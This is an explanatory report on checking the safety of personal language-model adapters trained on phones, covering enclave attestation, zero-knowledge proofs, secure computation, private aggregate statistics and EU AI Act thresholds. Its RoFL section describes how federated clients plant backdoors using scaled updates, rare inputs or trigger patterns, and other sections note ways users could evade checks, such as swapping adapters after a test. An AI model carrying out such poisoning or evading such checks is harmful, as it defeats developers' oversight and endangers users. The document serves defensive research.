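The greater risk, as with any test that reports to the developer, is that the developer adds questions about the user. Even a one-bit result could reveal an illness if the program reported "fail" whenever the adapter named a particular drug. Outsiders can notice a new version of the program from its published hash, but somebody has to examine each version to find out what it tests for. A strict limit on the number of reports would also reduce this risk.

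The developer may not need a report. The enclave could keep a new adapter encrypted and release the key only if the adapter passes, much as Google's ledger releases keys only to approved programs. A user whose adapter failed would keep the previous one and could try training again, and the developer would learn nothing about any user. To find out how often adapters fail, the developer could collect private statistics through enclaves rather than individual results.

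### The adapter that was tested and the adapter in use

A signed pass applies to one adapter and doesn't by itself stop the user from loading another afterwards. To prevent this, the software that runs the model would have to hash each adapter it loads and refuse any without a signed pass. That software would also need protection, so the model would have to run in an enclave, as Google plans for AISeal.

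*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) protects device makers' intellectual property by embedding a watermark in a language model's internal activations. An enclave can check for the watermark to ensure that a device runs only authorised models. A device maker can watermark its model before shipping it, but a personal adapter doesn't exist until the user has trained it, so the enclave would have to add the watermark after the safety test.

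Frequent updates would also be a problem. Liu and colleagues' LOCAL system deployed 34 adapter versions in one test, and running a 25-minute safety test on each would take more than 14 hours.

The company could instead keep the personal adapter in an enclave on its server, where the user can't replace it. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes a plan for Google's cloud assistant to remember things about each user between sessions. The memory would stay encrypted with keys held only on the user's devices, which would verify the server's software before sending data. The plan covers stored information rather than adapters, but a personal adapter could work in a similar way, and the server could test it before every use.

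The user would lose the simplest form of privacy, which is keeping all data on the phone. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) find AI features less worrying when they run entirely on the device. They question whether enclaves on a company's server solve the problem.

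### Chips and older phones

All of these arrangements rely on the companies that make the chips and issue the signing keys. Someone who extracts a signing key from one phone can sign a "pass" for any adapter, and perhaps sell that service until the manufacturer revokes the key. Cryptographic proofs about hidden weights could avoid this dependence on hardware, but they require much more computation.

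In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat several widely used enclaves with fairly cheap equipment. The manufacturers replied that their products weren't designed to withstand physical attacks. A stranger would have to get into a data centre to attack a company's server this way, but the person the developer would be checking already has physical access to the phone.

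Many phones can't produce the necessary evidence. Android's documentation strongly recommends remote attestation for protected virtual machines from Android V, the 2024 version, but doesn't require it. Older phones have a more limited feature. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, phones have been able to prove that a cryptographic key is stored in their hardware since Android 7.0. This helps show that a message came from a real phone, but it doesn't show how the phone trained an adapter. A developer could deny personal adapters to people with older phones, who may be unable to afford new ones, or allow adapters on those phones and accept that its guarantee covers only some users.

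### Who the phone answers to

When phones check Google's server, individuals get evidence about a company much more powerful than they are. If the company checks their phones, it can refuse to serve anyone whose software it hasn't approved. People modify their phones for good reasons, such as keeping an old one secure after the manufacturer stops updating it, or studying what an app does. A modified phone might fail attestation even if its adapter were safe.

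Signal, the encrypted messaging app, has raised a similar concern about who sets the rules. In November 2026, it began blocking phones' built-in assistants from reading its messages on screen. According to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026), Signal argues that confidential computing (processing data inside enclaves) doesn't fully address its concern, because operating system companies still decide which privacy guarantees to offer. The same would be true of attested adapters, because whoever publishes the list of approved programs decides what people may run. The publisher could use the list to exclude a competitor's software or enforce a government's restrictions.

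Owners could keep control if phones let them sign any report they liked, but the reports would then be useless to the developer. It is hard to see a compromise, and for personal adapters, taking control away from owners would probably add little safety. Honest users can run the same safety test without proving the result to anyone, and a determined user can avoid the check entirely by using an open-weight model.

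The case for attestation is stronger in federated learning, because one altered phone can damage a model that other people use. Attestation also burdens the owner less, since a phone that fails the check can be left out of training while its owner keeps using the keyboard.

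## Zero-knowledge proofs about hidden weights: RoFL and VeriLoRA

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Unlike remote attestation, it needs no trusted hardware. In principle, a phone could use one to show that its personal adapter had passed a safety test without sending the adapter to anyone. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, which depends heavily on what the phone has to prove.

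### How a proof works

The prover first commits to the hidden numbers, which fixes them without revealing them. One common method, the Pedersen commitment, turns a value v and a random number r into

C = gᵛ · hʳ mod p

where g, h and p are public. Suppose g is 2, h is 3 and p is 23. To commit to 3 with an r of 2, the prover calculates 8 × 9 = 72 and publishes the remainder after division by 23, which is 3. Nobody can work out v from this, because a v of 0 with an r of 1 gives the same result. With numbers this small, the prover could also switch to that second pair later. With the enormous numbers in real systems, nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair, so the prover can't change the value.

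The next step is to express the claim as arithmetic. "This update has a length of at most 5" becomes "the squares of these numbers add up to at most 25". For a claim about a language model's output, the arithmetic includes every multiplication and addition the model performs.

The prover then must show that the arithmetic is right without revealing the numbers. Many systems use the sumcheck protocol, which replaces a long sum with a few random checks. Suppose the prover claims that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y adds up to 10 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

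1. The prover adds the two cases for y and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, which gives 23. The prover sends f(5, y) = 11 + y, and the verifier checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, which gives 18, and checks that f(5, 7) really is 18. The prover's commitment to f makes this possible without revealing the rest of f.

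A prover who falsely claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false line in step 1, such as 3 + 5x. This line agrees with the true one only at x = 0. At x = 5 it gives 28 instead of 23, and the prover has to keep supporting the wrong number until the last check exposes it. Real systems pick x from so many possible values that a cheating prover has almost no chance of going undetected. They also hide the intermediate lines, which would otherwise leak information. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

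The verifier does not need to be online while the prover builds the proof. The prover can derive the "random" choices from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, so the proof is a file that anyone can check.

### RoFL: proving that an update is small

In Gboard, phones clip their own updates, and secure aggregation prevents the server from checking that they did. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by having each client prove that its hidden update is within a limit.

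RoFL can limit either the L2 norm or the L∞ norm of a client's update. The L2 norm is the update's ordinary length, which for (3, −4, 12) is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. The L∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign, which is 12 in this example. An L2 limit lets a client change a few weights a lot if it changes the others little, while an L∞ limit caps the change to each weight separately.

The client sends a commitment to each entry of its update, using the secure aggregation masks as the random numbers. Multiplying commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. In the example above, the commitment to 3 is 3, and a commitment to 2 with an r of 4 is 2. Their product, 6, is the commitment to 5 with an r of 6. The server can therefore still recover the total of all the updates. Each client's proof applies to exactly the numbers that go into that total.

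For an L∞ limit, the client proves that every entry lies within the allowed range. For an L2 limit, it also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the sum of the squares is small enough. It still must prove a range for each entry, because the arithmetic wraps around. If numbers wrapped at 101, the square of 45, 2,025, would count as only 5.

On a server with 16 virtual processor cores, proving that 8,192 entries were within an L∞ limit took 5.5 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.57 seconds. The commitments and proof came to about 1.6 megabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for the entries themselves. The times and data size grow roughly in proportion to the number of entries. The rank-4 adapter that Augenstein and colleagues used for Gemma 3 1B has 630,272 weights, so a proof for it would take about seven minutes on the same machine and require an upload of about 120 megabytes.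 A proof for the smallest Gboard models, which have 2.4 million weights, would take 27 minutes. Checking 6,500 updates of that size would take the server about 300 hours of machine time per round.

Lycklama and colleagues describe ways to reduce this. With an L∞ limit, the server can ask for proofs about a random selection of entries after a client has committed to its update. If 1% of entries broke the limit, checking 500 would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A client that broke the limit in only one entry would probably go undetected, but it could do much less damage. The shortcut is unsafe for an L2 limit, because a single unchecked entry can wrap around and hide an update of any size.

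### What the limit stopped

The team tested backdoors in two image models, one for handwritten digits and one for small photos. Without a limit, a single client could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for digits or 100 for photos. An L2 limit stopped this, even when the attacker adapted to it.

A client that took part in every round was harder to stop, and its success depended on what it attacked. A backdoor meant to make the digit model read ordinary 7s as 1s worked less than 10% of the time. One that targeted European-style 7s, which were rare in the training data, worked half the time after 75 rounds. In the photo model, a backdoor for pictures of one airline's planes took 500 rounds to work half the time. Honest clients had few or no examples of either kind of rare image, so their updates did little to correct the model. Adding an artificial pattern of pixels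 to ordinary images made them behave like rare ones, and the attack worked again.

In a language model, a secret phrase would probably work like the pattern of pixels. But a Gboard phone can join only a few rounds, so an attacker would need many phones to sustain the attack.

A limit on an update's size can't stop such an attack because it doesn't restrict the update's direction. The update (−3, 4, −12) has the same two norms as (3, −4, 12) but pushes every weight the opposite way. A client may submit any update within the limit, and small updates in one direction add up over many rounds. An attacker can stay within the limit by training on misleading examples and otherwise following the protocol.

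The system in *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also requires clients to prove something about the direction of their hidden updates. It checks the updates' cosine similarity, which would catch an update that points the opposite way but could miss one that differs from honest updates in only a few important weights.

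*Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Thai, 2022) proposes that the client instead run a backdoor detector on its own update and prove that the update passed. The server then learns the result without seeing the update. But the proof shows only that the client ran the detector correctly, so any backdoor the detector misses still gets through.

### VeriLoRA: proving that training followed the rules

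VeriLoRA proves a much more complicated claim, that someone trained a LoRA adapter correctly on particular data. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system under its earlier name. The prover commits to the base weights, the adapter, the training examples and the intermediate results of the calculation, and the verifier sees none of them.

Each training step has three parts: a forward pass, a backward pass and an update to the adapter. For the adapter matrix A, the update is

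new A = old A − η · ∂L/∂A

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂A describes how the loss changes with each entry of A, and η is the learning rate. The same rule applies to B. This is a simpler rule than many training programs use. AdamW, for example, also keeps two running averages for each weight, which a proof would have to cover.

Most of the computation in all three parts is matrix multiplication. Each entry in a product is a sum of smaller products, so the prover can use the sumcheck protocol for the whole matrix at once. The verifier needs only one random point from each matrix, which it can check using the commitments.

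Other steps don't reduce to addition and multiplication, such as the activation function, a curve that the model applies to each number between matrix products. For these, both sides use a public table of correct inputs and outputs. Suppose the function squared its input and the table held the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and combines each pair as input + 10 × output, giving 0, 11 and 42. An input of 2 with the correct output of 4 also gives 42, but a false output of 5 gives 52, which isn't among the table's combined values.

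To check many calculations at once, the prover shows that

Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

where the sᵢ are the hidden combined values, the tⱼ are the table's values, mⱼ is how often each table value occurs, and β is another random number. If the hidden values are 42, 11 and 42 and β is 8, the left side is 1/50 + 1/19 + 1/50. The right side is 0/8 + 1/19 + 2/50, which is the same. A value that isn't in the table would almost certainly make the two sides differ.

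Each table has 65,536 entries, so the prover has to round numbers to fit. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, uses exponentials over a range too wide for one table. VeriLoRA splits each exponential into five parts, looks up each part separately and multiplies the results.

Liao and colleagues measured the cost of one training step on a single example.

| | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | OPT, 13 billion weights |
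| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the commitments | 156 seconds | 554 seconds |
| Making the proof | 122 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Checking the proof | 1.9 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |

The reported results include the size of the commitments but not of the proof. The tests ran on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, in a machine with 192 processor cores and 503 gigabytes of main memory.

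This is a large advance on earlier proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with only 10 million weights.

Producing VeriLoRA's proofs is still far beyond what a phone can do. Training on 405 reviews took 1.74 hours on Geyko and colleagues' iPhone. At VeriLoRA's speed, committing to and proving a single pass through that many examples would take about 31 hours on the data-centre machine. If every step needed new commitments, the commitments would total 55 gigabytes. The user could have a server produce the proof, but that server would see the data and the adapter.

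Proving only some of the steps would save time but would make cheating easier. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, calculate that ten random checks in a run of 200 steps have a 5% chance of hitting a single altered step, and a 41% chance if ten steps were altered. Their own system uses no zero-knowledge proofs. Instead, an auditor repeats selected training steps and compares the results with sealed records. In a test with a seven-billion-weight model, the auditor found a false record after about two and a half minutes. But the auditor needs the training data and the adapter, so this method is much better suited to a company that has paid someone else to train its model than to a person with private messages.

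### Proving that the finished model passes a test

For safety, a developer cares more about how the finished model behaves than about how the phone trained the adapter. Liang and colleagues designed a system that proves the model's score on a test rather than how it was trained. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test, and the trainer proves the resulting score. Because the weights are fixed before the auditor chooses the test, the trainer can't adjust them to suit it. The computation needed for the proof also doesn't depend on how long the training took.

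For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a test of 512 tokens, the reported times are 41 to 59 seconds to make the proof and less than half a second to check it. The proof is 17 to 20 megabytes. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but only once per model. For a model with 13 billion weights, making the proof takes 131 seconds.

These times are estimates because the team didn't run a complete proof for a real model. They measured the individual operations on synthetic numbers, some at only a few sizes, and added up the results according to each model's design. The tests also used an A100, this time with 40 gigabytes of memory. Softmax accounted for more than half of the proving time in the smaller models.

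At those speeds, 300 harmful requests of 512 tokens each would take between 3.4 and 4.9 hours on that GPU, and shorter requests would take less time. With a personal adapter, the developer already has the base weights and could commit to them once for everyone, so the phone would have to commit only to the much smaller adapter. The proof would still have to cover the whole model, since the adapter affects everything calculated after it.

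The choice of score also matters. The team suggests using the model's loss on a set of refusals, which measures how likely the model is to produce those exact words. If a refusal has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 80%, the chance of the exact refusal is 11%. The other 89% could be refusals in different words or harmful answers, and the score wouldn't show which.

It would be better to test the answers the model writes. The phone could generate an answer normally and then prove that each token was the model's most likely choice, which takes a single pass over the request and answer together. To have the answer judged, the phone could send it to the developer, which might reveal something about the user, or run a guard model and prove that calculation too.

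Researchers are already developing proofs that a hidden model produced a given answer. According to Liao and colleagues, zkLLM has handled models with up to 13 billion weights, and zkGPT can prove an output of GPT-2, a model with 117 million weights, in under 25 seconds. Xia and colleagues describe newer systems that save time by proving only selected parts of the calculation. One of them, NanoZK, proves the calculation layer by layer, but its full guarantee requires a proof for every layer.

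The three kinds of claim have therefore reached quite different stages.

| Claim | Largest model in the tests | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The update is within a limit (RoFL) | 818,000 weights | Federated training with proofs |
| The training followed the rule (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion weights | One training step on one example |
| The finished model gets a certain score (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion weights | Individual operations, added up to estimate the total |

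### Testing an adapter that neither side reveals

With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone does the calculation itself. Secure multi-party computation would instead let the phone and the developer run the test together without showing each other their inputs. The adapter would stay hidden from the developer, and the test requests could stay hidden from the user.

Each side holds a share of every number. Suppose a weight of 6 is the sum of 2 and 4, and an input of 5 is the sum of 1 and 4. The phone holds 2 and 1, and the developer holds 4 and 4. To multiply 6 by 5, they need four products:

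2 × 1 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 30

The phone and the developer can each calculate one of the first two alone. The last two combine a number from each side, so calculating them requires exchanging disguised messages.

A language model needs many such calculations. The billion-weight Llama model that Alfarra and colleagues tested uses 2.1 billion operations per token, so 300 answers of 100 tokens would take about 63 trillion. The two sides can combine many multiplications in one message, but they have to wait for each other. If a model had 20 layers and each layer needed ten exchanges of 50 milliseconds, the waiting alone would add 10 seconds per token, or about 17 minutes per answer. The two sides could run all 300 requests in parallel, but the phone would then have to handle all their traffic at once.

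Homomorphic encryption needs fewer messages, because it allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The phone would encrypt the adapter, and the developer would run the test without being able to read the weights. The method that Nguyen and Thai use to combine federated updates has the property

E(a) · E(b) = E(a + b)

where E(a) is the encrypted form of a. Multiplying two encrypted numbers therefore adds the hidden ones. That is enough to sum updates, but a language model also has to multiply hidden numbers by each other, which requires fully homomorphic encryption and much more computation.

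Even the simpler kind makes data much larger. In Paillier encryption, a common version of this method, an encrypted number typically takes 512 bytes. Encrypting the 630,272 weights of the rank-4 adapter one at a time would increase their size from about 1.3 megabytes to 323 megabytes. Packing several weights into each encrypted number would reduce this.

Encryption also doesn't make the result trustworthy. Only the phone can decrypt the test's outcome, so a user could report a pass whatever the outcome was, unless the phone proved that it had decrypted it correctly. With multi-party computation, the user could enter a harmless adapter in place of the real one. Adding proofs to fix these problems can be slow. When Lycklama and colleagues tried proving their L∞ limit for numbers under a type of encryption that can support both addition and multiplication, the fastest version took 208 seconds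 instead of 5.5.

RoFL rejected general-purpose secure computation because comparing clients' updates that way would take too much computation, and its largest model had fewer than a million weights. Running hundreds of requests through a model a thousand times larger is much harder. For now, an enclave is a far more realistic place to test a private adapter, if the developer trusts the chip.

### Safety, data and the adapter in use

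Even with faster proofs, the developer would still have to decide what to prove. A prover can show that a number is below 25 or that a model's loss on certain text is below 2, but nobody has a formula for whether a language model is safe. The developer has to choose a test as a substitute, and the proof can't improve the test. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as a broader guarantee of safety.

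A proof also can't establish that the training data was honest. VeriLoRA can show that an adapter was trained on the data the prover committed to, but a user can commit to harmful examples and train on them correctly. Xia and colleagues state that their audits can't detect such data. Liu and Lu's team tries to establish where data came from by using the owner's secret key to add a hidden watermark to training images. The watermark shows that someone with the key vouched for an image's time and place, but the image could still be fake. Even honest data wouldn't guarantee a safe personal adapter, since training on harmless messages can also weaken refusals.

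As with attestation, the phone may also run a different adapter from the one it tested. It could prove that each answer came from the tested adapter, but proving a few hundred tokens takes about a minute of data-centre computing, which would make the assistant too slow to use. The proofs cover a rounded version of the model, so a phone that normally uses more precise numbers may give slightly different answers from the version it tested.

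RoFL avoids this problem because the server adds up the same commitments that appear in the proofs, so a client can't give a proof about one update and contribute another. But with a personal adapter, the developer receives only the proof, and the adapter used to answer the user never leaves the phone.

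## Google's private usage statistics as a way to measure safety across users

If personal adapters stay on phones and the phones report nothing about them, a developer could damage thousands of models with one bad update and never find out. The total number of failures would be enough to reveal the problem, without identifying whose models failed. Google already collects totals from phones without showing its staff the individual records.

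*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) uses "silent failures" to mean faults in personalised models that privacy protections make hard to detect, such as weakened refusals. Of the twelve benchmarks the paper compares, the six for federated learning reveal little about how models behave, and the six that test behaviour need direct access to the model. Oh and Bui therefore want auditing methods that work from aggregate results alone.

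Google has tried a similar approach on personal models. In *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) had phones train a small next-word model on the older 80% of their owners' text, test it on the rest, and send back only accuracy figures. With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19%, and 47% of users gained at least two percentage points. With a learning rate ten times higher, many users got a worse model. The team also proposed a check on the phone that would reject a personal model if it didn't help its owner. A developer could use the same arrangement to count the requests that personal models no longer refuse, but this study measured only word prediction.

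Combining results from many devices also makes them more reliable. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021), which describes a similar system for speech recognition, notes that one device often has too little test data to give a meaningful result.

### Sorting transcripts inside an enclave

In October 2025, Google announced a system that can analyse free text as well as numbers. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it extends the enclave system that finds new words for Gboard. Phones still upload encrypted records, but a language model inside the enclave now answers a question about each one, such as "What topic is being discussed?" As in the Gboard system, another program then limits how much each upload can add to the counts, and only noisy totals leave the enclave.

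The first product to use it was Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. The phone uploads some transcripts if the user has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. A Gemma model with four billion weights then sorts them into topics such as reminders and business meetings. Google published the breakdown with an ε of 1, so one user's data can make any result at most 2.7 times more likely.

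Lagzdin and Ramage call this a user-level guarantee, but Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that it covers a single upload, so it covers a user only if that user uploads once. By simple addition, someone who uploaded every week for a year could have a total ε of 52, which is hardly a limit. Google planned to let the enclave group uploads by user and period, so that a developer could set a true weekly limit per person.

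Developers can change the question they ask the language model as often as they like. Even if somebody wrote a question to single out one person, the limit and the noise would hide that person's answer. Phones also restrict how many totals may include each upload.

### Zero-trust aggregation

Someone who broke into the enclave could read the transcripts, and researchers keep finding new side channels that leak information from enclaves. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system that adds a second layer of protection. Phones encrypt numbers so that the server can add them up without decrypting any individual number, even inside the enclave.

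In a simplified example, three phones hold 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means that a fault occurred. They add random keys of 6, 9 and 4, and send 6, 10 and 5, a total of 21. To recover the real total, the server needs the sum of the keys but must not learn any single key. Each phone therefore splits its key between two other phones, which act as a committee.

| | Key | Part for committee member 1 | Part for committee member 2 |
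| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Phone B | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Phone C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 19 | 11 | 8 |

The committee members send only their sums, 11 and 8. The server subtracts the total, 19, from 21 and gets 2, the number of phones that had the fault. The real system uses a more elaborate method, lattice-based encryption, and adds noise to the result.

Google's earlier secure aggregation needed phones to stay connected through several rounds of messages. In the new design, a phone sends one message and can then disconnect. Other phones occasionally serve on committees.

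In Willow, a 2025 protocol of this general kind, the committee's work grows in proportion to the number of phones. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) reduced that work enough to check a total from eight million clients in under a second. They also found and closed a gap in Willow's security proof. With cryptography, users do not have to rely entirely on the chip, but they still depend on researchers getting the proofs right.

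The new design also can't replace the October system for every purpose. It adds up numbers, so the phone must first turn any text into a number. That keeps the text on the phone, but the smaller models on phones are less accurate, which is partly why Cheu and colleagues chose to classify transcripts on a server.

### Product use and one safety filter

Google hasn't reported using either system to count models that have lost their refusals. In Recorder, it has measured what people record. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a second model in the enclave could also rate the accuracy of Recorder's summaries. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, June 2026) still listed such rating as future work. Google was then running the system without AI accelerators, in batches of up to about 100,000 records. Google also uses this kind of analytics to collect usage statistics for its cloud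 assistants, according to its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025).

The zero-trust system comes closer to measuring safety. Gascón and Raykova announced that it would help evaluate SafetyCore, an Android service whose classifiers warn users about sensitive images. They want to measure the classifiers' true positive rate, which is the share of unwanted content they catch. That would test a safety filter, but not whether a language model refuses harmful requests.

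Counting alerts also isn't enough to measure the classifier's error rate. If SafetyCore flags 900 images, the developer still needs to know how many alerts were correct and how many unwanted images the classifier missed. Gascón and Raykova mention "metadata indicative of the effectiveness" of the tools but don't explain how Google would get these figures.

The plan may also conflict with what Google has told users. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, classification runs only on the device and the results "aren't shared with Google". Google could argue that an anonymous total is not a user's result, but a user who relied on that promise might reasonably disagree.

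### A hypothetical million users

Suppose that a million people have personal adapters and that 1,000 of these adapters have lost their refusals. Each phone sends a 1 if a classifier judges its model to be broken and a 0 otherwise. A standard way to protect the total is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. Its standard deviation is

√2 · c/ε

where c is the most that one user can change the count. With c and ε both at 1, this is about 1.4. If the classifier made no mistakes, the published total would be between 990 and 1,010 more than 99.99% of the time.

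A realistic classifier does much more damage to the result than the noise does. If it caught all 1,000 broken models but also flagged 1% of the other 999,000, it would add about 9,990 false reports and bring the total to 10,990. The developer could correct for this if it knew the error rate. With N users, a total of T, a false-alarm rate of f and a detection rate of s, its estimate of the number of broken models is

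(T − fN) / (s − f)

With s at 100% and f at 1%, this gives 990/0.99, or 1,000 broken models. But if the developer thought f was 0.9%, it would estimate about 2,000, and if it thought f was 1.1%, its estimate would be slightly below zero. To measure f to within a tenth of a percentage point, it would have to run the classifier on roughly 38,000 models it knew were safe. Even then, the classifier might make different mistakes on invented users' models than on real users' models.

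The example also assumes that a classifier can recognise a broken model from a user's records. Most people rarely make dangerous requests, so a model could lose its tendency to refuse them without any sign of this in its owner's conversations.

The phone could get better evidence by giving the adapted model 20 harmful test requests and judging the answers locally. Suppose an intact model fails each request 7% of the time, including the judge's mistakes, and a broken one fails 75% of the time. If phones reported a fault only after ten or more failures, the total would include about 996 of the 1,000 broken models and probably no more than one or two intact ones. This assumes mistakes are independent, and a judge that repeatedly misread one user's style of answer would cause more false reports. But the test is short, and the phone would send only one encrypted number.

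A fault that affected only three users would remain hidden. Noise alone raises a count of zero to 3 or higher about 2.5% of the time, so a developer that tracked 200 harmless categories would expect about five to reach that level by chance. The developer could reduce the noise by raising ε, but each user would then have less privacy.

### What a developer can do with a total

Totals are most useful for comparing one version of a model with another. If a new base model doubles the number of broken adapters to 2,000 in the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, the total rises from 10,990 to about 11,980. Most of the reports are still false, but the number of false reports barely changes, so they largely cancel out in the comparison. The rise of 990 is far larger than the random variation in the difference, about 140.

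The developer could give the new version to a random half of users first, so that a change in how people used their phones would affect both halves. If the updated half did worse, the developer could withdraw the update or fix the training program. It should also recheck the classifier on the new model, whose answers may cause new kinds of classification errors.

Oh and Bui warn that an overall total can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose only 10,000 of the million users write in a particular language, and an update breaks 500 of their models. Those 500 are 0.05% of all users, a change the developer could easily mistake for a small shift in the classifier's error rate. But within the language group, reports would rise from about 110 to 595. If each user counts towards only one language, publishing separate totals needs no extra noise.

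The developer can't tell from these figures which users to warn. That requires a check on the phone, such as the gate Wang and colleagues proposed, which could reject an unsafe adapter and keep the previous one. The developer could then count rejections, and a sudden rise would suggest that its training program was at fault.

A count also measures only what somebody chose to count. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a different method, which groups similar conversations, extracts keywords and has a language model summarise them, all under differential privacy. This method might uncover a fault that nobody had thought to look for, provided that enough users had it.

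### Missing and false reports

Recorder's statistics include only users who agreed to take part, and a safety survey would probably have the same limitation. Suppose 300,000 of the million users joined, and they had only 150 of the 1,000 broken models. Scaling up to all users would give an estimate of 500, half the true number. Collecting more reports from the same kind of user wouldn't correct the error. Changes over time would be more trustworthy, as long as the same sort of people kept taking part.

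People who removed their models' refusals on purpose have a reason to opt out or falsely report that their model passed. The developer would therefore mostly learn about safety failures that users didn't intend, as with any check on a phone that its owner controls.

Someone could also send false alarms. Each report is limited to adding 1 to the count, but a person who controlled 1,000 phones could double the apparent number of broken models. Differential privacy doesn't verify reports, so the developer would need other evidence, such as tests on its own devices, before it withdrew an update.

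As in Gboard, Google could add fake participants to isolate one person's answer, but the noise limits what it would learn. If Google initially thought 0 and 1 equally likely, with an ε of 1 it could become at most 73% sure of the answer.

Cheu and colleagues show that even a setting the system chooses automatically needs this protection. Their system limits how many categories one upload can count towards, and it bases the limit on the 83rd percentile of category counts in a sample. For example, Alice's record might belong to "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker could mix it with 82 fake records that belong to one category and 17 that belong to two. The exact 83rd percentile would then be 1 if Alice's record belonged to one category and 2 if it belonged to both, which would reveal her answer. The system therefore also adds noise when it estimates the percentile.

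### A machine that reads conversations

Some users will object that a company's software still reads what they said, even if no employee can. Google has a good answer to part of this objection, because the enclave runs published code, the language model's memory is cleared after each transcript, and the released totals reveal little about any one person.

Differential privacy protects individuals, not groups. An accurate total can show that many workers in one town are discussing a strike, and an employer or government could use that against all of them. Developers can also change the questions they ask of the data without asking users again, so someone who agreed to help improve summaries may later contribute to a count of political opinions. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing every question and asking for consent to each kind of use.

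A recording may also capture the speech of people other than the phone's owner. One person can turn on "Improve for everyone" and upload a transcript of a meeting whose other participants never agreed to the upload.

To measure refusals, the developer can avoid most of these objections by using test requests instead of conversations. Each phone would contribute only one number through zero-trust aggregation. The developer would learn less about how its models behave in real conversations, where harm may build up over many messages, but could still tell whether an update had damaged refusals across its users.

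## European law on models changed on a user's device

Two sets of EU rules apply to personal adapters. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places duties on companies that supply models, and privacy law limits what those companies may learn from a user's phone. Regulators have published guidelines on how they interpret both, but the guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the laws mean.

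### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A model that does only a narrow set of tasks well is exempt, so these rules almost certainly don't cover Gboard's word predictors.

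Phone assistants are close to the line. For large language models, the Commission estimates the number of training operations as

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 3 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations, so it is covered. One of the Commission's own examples has more weights, 3.8 billion, but only 3.3 trillion training tokens. It comes to 7.5 × 10²², which is below the line.

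The Act places stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced models and could spread widely through the EU. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 3-billion-weight model would need about 556 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

### A third of the original training

A company that supplies a model under its own name is the model's provider. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

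For the example model, the one-third threshold is 6 × 10²² operations. Adapting the model on one million tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the threshold is about 3.3 million times higher. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so whether an adaptation reaches the threshold depends only on the number of tokens. Somebody who wrote a million tokens a year would need 3.3 million years to reach it. For a LoRA adapter, the formula slightly overstates the work, because the phone doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights.

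If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ floating-point operations for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. Training a personal adapter takes far less computation than either. An app maker running federated training could get closer, because all the phones contribute to one model, but it would need 3.3 million phones, each training on a million tokens.

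The Commission set the bar high on purpose. Its *General FAQ* describes new providers as exceptional and says most fine-tuning won't create one.

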